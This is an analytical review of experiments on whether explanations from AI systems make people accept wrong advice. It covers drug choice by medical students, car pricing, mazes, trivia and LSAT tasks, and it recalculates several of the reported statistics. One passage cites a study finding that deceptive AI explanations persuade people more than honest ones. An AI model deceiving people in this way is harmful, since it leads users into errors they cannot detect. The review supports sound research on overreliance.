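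Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the mistake by contradicting themselves. For example, the wrong response to the Brazil question said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't.

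Explanations aren't necessarily harmless when their flaws show. Most of the people who saw a contradiction in Kim and colleagues' study still accepted the wrong answer, although the passages were under 180 words long and required no special knowledge. It's also unclear whether the contradictions helped, because Kim and colleagues only found them afterwards, in the explanations for three questions that may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

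### Medical students choosing drugs

The participants in these experiments were members of the public with little at stake. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and chose one of five drugs for each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The cases came from a bank of medical exam questions, so each had one correct answer.

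For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded them for giving honest probabilities. The model was right 73.4% of the time, whereas the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions in an earlier test.

Half of the students saw only the model's advice, and the other half also saw its medical reasoning. In one case, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack had very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The model recommended the statin atorvastatin over fenofibrate. Its explanation compared his test results with recommended levels and gave his high risk as the reason to start with a statin.

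When the model was right, students gave the correct drug an average weight of 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one. When the model was wrong, the averages were 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one. Explanations therefore raised the average by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The paper calls these figures "diagnostic accuracy", but they measure how much weight students gave the correct drug, not how often they chose it.

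Since the model was right in about 73% of cases, the net effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

As with interface A, whether explanations help overall depends on how harmful the errors are. Here, explanations would do more harm than good if a point lost on wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained on right advice.

Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It is undated, but the version with the larger figures is probably more recent because it cites a web page accessed in November 2025. That version's numbers are also more consistent with each other, whereas the undated version reports a net gain of 3.2 points when its own figures imply only about 1.9.

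The harm was concentrated among students whose first choice was correct. When the model was wrong, these students put 21.3% on the correct drug if the advice came with an explanation and 35.7% if it didn't. Explanations could do little harm to students whose first choice was wrong, since they gave the correct drug less than 5% either way. When the model was right, explanations helped these students, raising the weight they gave to the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

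Although these students all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, explanations evidently still led some of them to abandon a correct one.

Khanna and colleagues also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations made students change their beliefs more, and that this increase was larger after wrong advice than after right advice. This measure is hard to interpret because a student who already favors the correct drug has much less room to move towards it than towards a wrong one. Even without explanations, students changed their beliefs more after wrong advice. The result therefore shows that explanations were persuasive when the model was wrong, but it isn't a clean test of whether students could tell good advice from bad.

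### Did probabilities make the harm worse?

Half of the students in each group saw a single recommendation. The others saw the model's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explanations did more harm when students saw the probabilities, although Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to reduce the harm by making students more cautious. The table shows the average weight students gave to the correct drug.

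| Form of advice | Model right, no explanation | Model right, explanation | Model wrong, no explanation | Model wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the model was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation and by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students unsure, and that the explanation then resolved their doubts in favor of the wrong drug.

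The 6.6-point loss was statistically significant and the 3.1-point loss was not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. That difference is 3.5 points, and the standard errors in the paper imply that it has a standard error of about 3.2. A related test, of how far students' beliefs moved towards the wrong advice, gave only weak evidence of a difference.

Second, when the model was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still gave more weight to the correct drug than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. The second option probably helped, since it was sometimes the right drug. Explanations removed only part of the protection that the probabilities had provided.

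### How decisions can improve when judgment doesn't

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in real decisions as in the invented figures for interface A.

The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of them. The simplest display gave only the model's overall verdict. Others added an explanation, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications, or both. A decision counted as correct if it matched the answer set by three car experts, who had not seen the model's advice.

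| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

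People accepted right advice 67.8% of the time with the simplest display and 77.4% of the time with the richest. They also accepted wrong advice more often, with the rate rising from 56.2% to 64.6%. The share of correct decisions still rose by about 5 points because three-quarters of the advice was right.

Calculating d′ and c from the acceptance rates shows where that improvement came from. For the simplest display, d′ is 0.46 − 0.16, or about 0.31 before rounding. For the richest, it is 0.75 − 0.37 = 0.38. People were therefore hardly better at telling right advice from wrong, but c moved a long way towards accepting everything. If d′ had stayed at 0.31 and only c had changed, about 65.7% of decisions would have been correct, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from a greater general readiness to accept advice.

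Even the d′ of 0.38 probably overstates how well people judged the advice. Participants didn't give their own answer first, so this figure also counts cases where they would have agreed with the model anyway.

Accepting more advice was still reasonable for these participants. Someone who always agreed with the model would have been right 75% of the time, more often than participants were with any of the displays. When participants overrode the model, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. The richer display was better for a buyer who cares only about the number of correct decisions, but worse for a company that relies on its staff to catch the model's mistakes.

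The explanations were only partly responsible for the increase in accepted errors. Mishra and colleagues estimated the effect of each addition, explanations and separate verdicts, by averaging over the other. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but overrides of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separate verdicts reduced these overrides more clearly, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

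People seem to have read agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict, showing participants this reduced how often they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, which made agreement useless as a sign of accuracy. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often good evidence, but both verdicts here came from the same model and could share its errors.

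### Does expertise protect people?

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals recognize bad explanations. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made diagnoses with help from AI models, and biased models made their diagnoses considerably worse. According to the University of Michigan, the explanations showed that these models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who noticed this would have had good reason to ignore the advice, but the explanations did not help them recover from the decline in performance.

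In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made wrong answers more persuasive. The evidence from the clinicians shows only that explanations failed to undo the harm from bad advice, not that they added to it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from experience in a study of skin disease. Explanations from a language model made members of the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases. Both groups did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion first. The study was published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people with the most to gain from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

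Students fall somewhere in between, and the results for them differ. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When students saw misleading explanations, their confidence did not reliably distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations of correct advice produced a gain of only about 6 points, an effect that a trial with 111 students could easily miss.

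Khanna and colleagues also split their own students by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing the advice. Explanations did the most harm to students who were more accurate but less confident than average. When the model was wrong, explanations reduced the weight these students gave to the correct drug from 22.4% to 10.0%. The students who gained most from explanations were less accurate but more confident than average.

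This does not necessarily contradict the finding that experienced doctors were resilient, because the "competent" group in Khanna and colleagues' study consisted of students who did better than their classmates, not experienced doctors. These students were also more often right before they saw the model's mistake, so they had more correct answers to lose. The result is tentative, because the researchers described this part of the analysis as exploratory, and their test of whether the harm from wrong advice depended on competence was not statistically significant.

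### What explanations add on average

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared no AI, predictions alone, and predictions with explanations in an experiment. It also found that predictions tended to help, but that explanations added nothing specific.

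These results are compatible with the experiments above because they concern overall performance. An explanation that helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong can easily have an average effect near zero, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. The average depends on how often the AI is right. Given the effects Khanna and colleagues measured, explanations would have no average effect if the model were right about 44% of the time, and would help more as it became more accurate. A meta-analysis that finds no average benefit therefore doesn't show that explanations have no effect on overreliance.

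A larger and more recent meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, found that across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a reason to doubt that people are good at spotting an AI's mistakes, but it does not show whether explanations make them better or worse at it.

Several experiments, including the one with book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, found no clear increase in overreliance. Mishra and colleagues report that in a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, showing people which features had influenced the AI made them adopt more correct advice without making them less likely to override wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues' own explanations had much the same effect. In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors followed the AI's doses no more closely when the doses came with an explanation.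 In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, people who saw a reason accepted far fewer wrong suggestions.

The convoy result is evidence that a reason can help people catch mistakes. Most of the other results are weaker, because an experiment with too few wrong answers can miss an increase in overreliance. Mishra and colleagues used only 16 wrong listings, and each participant saw four. Their results are compatible with explanations lowering the odds that people override wrong advice by as much as 31%, which would be a substantial increase in overreliance, or raising those odds by as much as 20%, which would be a modest improvement in error detection.

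## Why would an explanation persuade people when the advice is wrong?

People probably take a plausible reason as a sign that advice is right, and an AI can often produce plausible reasons for wrong advice too. It is less clear how closely people read those reasons. Any explanation may persuade them because it makes the AI look competent, or they may judge an explanation's quality but be unable to tell that it supports a mistake. Length and style could also matter. Experiments with empty, irrelevant, long and forceful explanations help to separate these possibilities. Advice can also persuade people without any reasons, so explanations cause only part of overreliance.

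### Is any explanation enough?

Psychologists often distinguish between quick judgments, which rely on simple cues such as how confident a speaker sounds, and slower ones, which weigh what the speaker said. In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo applied this dual-process account to persuasion. They argued that people weigh arguments when they are willing and able to, and otherwise rely on cues. A hurried user might therefore notice that an AI has given a reason, assume the system is competent, and accept its advice without reading the reason closely.

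If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, an empty one should persuade them about as well as a real one. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier to give up their turn. Some heard no reason, some heard that the researcher was in a rush, and some heard only that the researcher had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

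The effect had limits even in the photocopier study. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small, and Langer's group proposed that people consider a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. Valerie Folkes partly replicated the study in 1985 and found that people did respond to the content of the reason, and were less helpful to someone who simply didn't want to wait. A doctor choosing a drug has more cause to think carefully than someone giving up a place in line.

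Eiband and colleagues tested whether empty explanations also work for AI advice. Thirty people used an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Four of the ten people who saw an empty explanation chose the salad, as did four of the ten who saw a real one, but none of the ten who saw no explanation did. Two people in the group with no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and all ten in the group with real ones.

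Groups of ten are too small to settle the matter, and the supposedly empty explanation promised people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who then chose the salad all said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise and not to the mere presence of a reason. The salad also wasn't clearly wrong advice, since it suited the mother's diet, though not her taste.

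In a larger test, *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, in place of human readers, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations did not make the judgments more accurate on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' reported confidence. A comparison with empty text suggested that the presence of text, not its content, caused the increase. The result is only a hint about people, who may react to extra text quite differently.

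Other experiments suggest that an explanation's content matters. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. If any explanation were enough to persuade people, weak ones should not have had this effect.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but on six of these it came with an explanation that was irrelevant to the solution. Students did worse on those six than on the seven with good explanations. This also suggests that they read the explanations, although the six puzzles may have been harder. The students were not significantly less confident in their answers on those six,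 so they may not have realized that anything was wrong with the explanations.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, too, people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but most still accepted them. People seem to react to some flaws without checking thoroughly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly reports that, in earlier research, people given long written explanations tended to believe those that sounded plausible without closely examining the facts or the logic.

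Even careful readers might be persuaded by wrong advice. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking, cites evidence that plausible advice can lead people to trust incorrect information, especially when they know little about the subject. Someone who has never heard of a drug can follow every step of an argument for it without being able to tell that one step is false.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

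Judging advice by the quality of its explanation works only if right advice tends to come with better explanations. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations strengthened medical students' belief in both right and wrong advice. To account for this, they built a mathematical model of what happens when right advice doesn't tend to come with better explanations.

Suppose that a student is choosing between five drugs and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. The model assumes that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to recommend any of the other four drugs. Let p be the probability that the student gave the recommended drug before seeing the advice, and let μ be the AI's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her belief in the recommended drug should become

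pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

Khanna and colleagues assume that an explanation multiplies pμ by exp(λq) in both the numerator and the denominator. Here q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly that quality sways the reader. The factor exp(λq) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power λq. It equals 1 if the explanation seems worthless or the reader ignores explanations, and is greater than 1 otherwise.

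If the student starts at 30%, the advice alone should raise her belief to 82%:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that the advice comes with an explanation of quality 0.8 and that her λ is 1. Since exp(0.8) is about 2.23, her belief rises to 91%:

(0.30 × 0.73 × 2.23) / (0.30 × 0.73 × 2.23 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 0.91

The extra 9 points are justified only if explanations tend to be more convincing when the advice is right. If a human colleague gives a convincing reason 80% of the time when she is right but only 40% of the time when she is wrong, a convincing reason doubles the odds that she is right, so a weight of about 2 is appropriate. If an AI gives convincing reasons 80% of the time in both cases, a convincing reason is no evidence that the advice is right, and the correct weight is 1. The recommended drug is still right in only 82% of cases like the student's,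 so the student is overconfident at 91%.

Khanna and colleagues argue that an AI's explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong because people treat them like explanations from other people, whose hesitation and hedging often reveal doubt. A language model generates its reasons from the details of the case, without access to the true answer, so its explanation can be just as fluent when its advice is wrong.

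The extra weight is most harmful when a student would otherwise have kept a correct answer. Suppose she assigns a probability of 80% to the right drug and 5% to another, and the AI then wrongly recommends the other drug. The table shows the model's predictions with the same explanation as before.

| | Before the advice | After the advice alone | After the advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
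| Right drug | 80% | 54% | 37% |
| Wrong drug the AI recommends | 5% | 36% | 56% |
| Other three drugs together | 15% | 10% | 7% |

The advice alone shakes her confidence, but she still favors the right drug. With the explanation, she switches to the wrong one.

The values of λ and q in this example are invented, and the effect in the experiment was weaker. Khanna and colleagues used each student's change in belief to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify that change. By their formula, a student who moves from 30% to 85% is treating the AI as 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.) When the advice was right, students treated the AI as 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%.

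These averages correspond to an explanation weight of roughly 1.4 for right advice and 1.2 for wrong advice. In the table, a weight of 1.2 would reduce belief in the right drug from 54% to 50%, not to 37%.

These results fit the model, but they don't show that the quality of the explanations swayed the students. All of the explanations contained real medical reasoning, so the results could have been the same if students were responding only to the presence of an explanation. A better test would give people good and bad explanations of the same advice. If only the presence of an explanation matters, both should be equally persuasive.

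The assumption that right and wrong advice get equally good explanations is also a simplification. Wrong answers sometimes come with visibly worse reasons, like the self-contradicting ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But they can come with better ones if someone sets out to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. In that case, a reader who trusts good explanations would do worse than one who ignores them.

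### Do length and style matter?

Length is an easy cue because readers can see it without reading the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people how likely it was that a language model's answers were correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words.

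People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, they would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have scored about 75% to 78% on the same measure, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the long explanations did not convey.

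The scores were low in all conditions partly because Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the wording sounded, regardless of whether the answer was right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and measured people's confidence in the answers, not their reliance on them.

Longer explanations also contain more claims, so people may have responded to the additional arguments rather than to length itself. A 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo shows how to separate the two. They gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who might have to take the exam found nine more persuasive only when the arguments were strong. Like the first group, Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little at stake, but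 most also lacked the knowledge to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

More explanation doesn't always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software that chooses actions based on its goals and its information about the world. People who got full explanations trusted a reliable system less than people who got none. The researchers speculate that the explanations were too long or complex. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them what they already knew.

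In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping their length roughly constant. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a short profile and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group got no explanation, while the others got one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

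Before the experiment, the researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people rely more on the AI, decide less accurately, and be worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Neither accuracy nor its match with confidence changed measurably, and the expectation about reliance was only partly right. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. The increase over the prediction alone was of borderline significance with persuasive explanations and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones.

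A plain reason was therefore enough to increase reliance. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. People also took longer to decide after seeing them, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Both results suggest that at least some people were reading the explanations and that not all explanations are equally effective.

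Marusich and colleagues also found that, with explanations, people's reliance on the AI's wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones, so people seemed to become worse at telling the two apart. They looked for this only after their main analysis, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that reliance increased.

### How much does the advice do on its own?

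*Right, No Matter Why* reviews earlier studies showing that people often trust algorithmic recommendations that come with no explanation. If the advice alone persuades most people, an explanation can't be the main reason they accept mistakes.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could see an AI's answer, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions that the model tended to get wrong.

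In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments, Studies 2 to 4, also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answers appeared automatically.

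| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. It also made them more confident. In Study 2, people without payment rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

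Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. Those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often, and in all three studies payment made people with the AI more accurate. This fits the dual-process idea that people think harder when they have a reason to. But most of the effect remained. In Study 3, the averages imply that paid participants would have lost about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it.

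Marcoccia and colleagues had also predicted that payment would do less to make people decline when an AI was available, but in all three studies the AI and the payment had largely independent effects.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to trip up the AI. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right could reasonably have followed the advice here. It is also unclear whether people trusted the AI, felt that answering was less risky once they had an answer to copy, or stopped noticing their own doubts after reading a fluent reply.

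The stored answers were only a few sentences long and contained almost no reasoning. One said that a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams* had a pet monkey, a female capuchin. A short, confident answer was therefore enough to stop most people from saying that they didn't know. However, the experiments didn't compare bare answers with explained ones, so they can't show how much an explanation would have added. Only 1% or 2% of unpaid participants' answers in Studies 2 to 4 were "I don't know" or similar, so a longer explanation could hardly have reduced that number.

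In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, averaged over right and wrong advice, students who saw no explanation changed their beliefs as if the AI were about 82% accurate, compared with about 86% for students who saw one. The AI was actually 73% accurate, so by this rough comparison, about two-thirds of the excess trust was there without any explanation.

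## When do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

Explanations can help people catch mistakes if they make the advice easier to check. The best evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five experiments where a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people accepted wrong advice less often than with the prediction alone. Results from other tasks are more mixed, partly because few real decisions have answers as easy to check as a route through a maze.

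### Is checking worth the effort?

A person who receives advice can work out the answer alone, check the advice, or accept it unchecked. The first two take time and mental effort. Accepting the advice takes almost none, but the person will be wrong whenever the AI is. The benefit of checking is whatever the person gains from being right, such as money or a patient's recovery. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort against the benefit, often without realizing it, and accept wrong advice when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. On this view, overreliance isn't just a product of the quick judgments that dual-process theory describes.

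Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each maze she solves correctly, and an AI that suggests answers is right 80% of the time. She earns an average of 40 cents per maze if she always accepts the AI's answer, and 50 cents if she always finds the right exit herself. If solving a maze feels like 30 cents' worth of effort, she will accept the AI's answer, because solving it herself earns her only 10 cents more. An explanation could change her choice if it reduced the effort of finding the right exit to less than 10 cents' worth.

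Now suppose that the AI also shows its route, and that tracing it costs her only 2 cents' worth of effort. She then has to solve the maze herself only when the route is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. Her average effort is

2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 cents

This is less than the 10 cents she gains, so checking is now worthwhile. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, checking would gain her only 2.5 cents and cost her 3.5. So people may not use even a good explanation when the AI is usually right. Gegoff's group similarly suspected that people stopped checking the group's vehicle program closely because it was so reliable.

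The same reasoning could account for many of the disappointing results with explanations. In Bansal's experiment with LSAT questions, for example, following the written argument probably took about as much effort as answering the question, so the explanation gave people little reason to check the AI's answer.

### The maze experiments

Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

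The first experiment, with 340 people, used easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones of 25 by 25 and hard ones of 50 by 50. Among people who saw only predictions, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighted paths made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where they saved people the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes. Overreliance was lower there with highlighted paths, but the difference was too uncertain to support the prediction.

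The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. A new group of 170 people got the AI's route as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to match to the maze step by step. On medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the same information as a highlighted path. They did about as well as people who saw no explanation, so having an explanation did not in itself make them more trusting.

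In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes on hard mazes as obvious as they could. For 15 people, the AI's suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The test was small, since each person saw only three wrong suggestions. Few real systems could offer an explanation like this, because an AI that could detect where its path broke the rules could also discard the path.

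The fourth experiment tested the account's claim about benefits by paying each of 114 people 1 cent per correct answer for part of the work and 50 cents for the rest. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance, as they had in the first experiment, which makes that earlier result more credible.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. The researchers offered 76 people a choice between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for solving it with an explanation as well. After each choice, they adjusted the smaller reward until it approached the amount that would make the two options equally attractive to that person. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for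 written directions. As the account predicts, people generally placed more value on the explanations that did more to reduce overreliance.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without any design that forces people to think. But mazes are an unusually favorable case. Each maze has one right answer, the explanations always showed the AI's route accurately, and everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall. Participants had also practiced with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right.

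### Checking an answer without solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a more general rule, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper compares a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is information that makes a solution quick to confirm even if it was very slow to find. Examples include a path through a maze and a passage from a trusted source that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace.

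When an AI classifies a film review as positive or negative, highlighting the words that influenced it usually doesn't help people check its answer. A reviewer might praise the special effects and then call the film terrible. If the AI highlights the praise and classifies the review as positive, the highlights accurately show what influenced it, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps people check the AI's answer matters more than whether it reflects how the AI reached that answer.

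If people can verify advice perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept its correct answers and do the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

To support their rule, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three it was also true without explanations. This pattern fits the rule, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known, so it isn't an independent test. The five also include the maze task.

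An explanation can let people confirm one kind of answer but not another. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. An explanation may also need to cover the alternatives. Fok and Weld expect that people checking which of three exits is closest would need to see the shortest path to each one.

An explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed Bansal's experiments with beer and book reviews and estimated that nearly all types of explanation could add almost no useful information to people's own judgments. A similar analysis beforehand would have predicted that the explanations wouldn't help much.

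### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on two very different tasks. People answered LSAT questions and solved visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. The explanation was either a written argument or a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Students could change their answer at each step.

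| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. It also didn't help them recover from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and a student had initially disagreed with it, accuracy was about 34% both before and after the explanation. However, students had already decided what to do with the AI's answer before they saw the explanation, which may have limited its effect.

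In the second experiment, each group of 20 students saw a different display. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues measured recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which a student both rejected the AI's answer and found the right one. Students recovered from 16.2% of mistakes when they saw a written explanation and from 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each option.

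That is a large gap, but the overall test for differences in recovery among the four AI displays fell just short of significance (p = .055). The groups also differed in more than the type of explanation. A language model made the predictions shown with written explanations, while a specialized image network made those shown with probabilities. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each group, so the mistakes may have been easier to spot in some groups than in others.

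The results for the LSAT questions were much more favorable to explanations. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| What students saw | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
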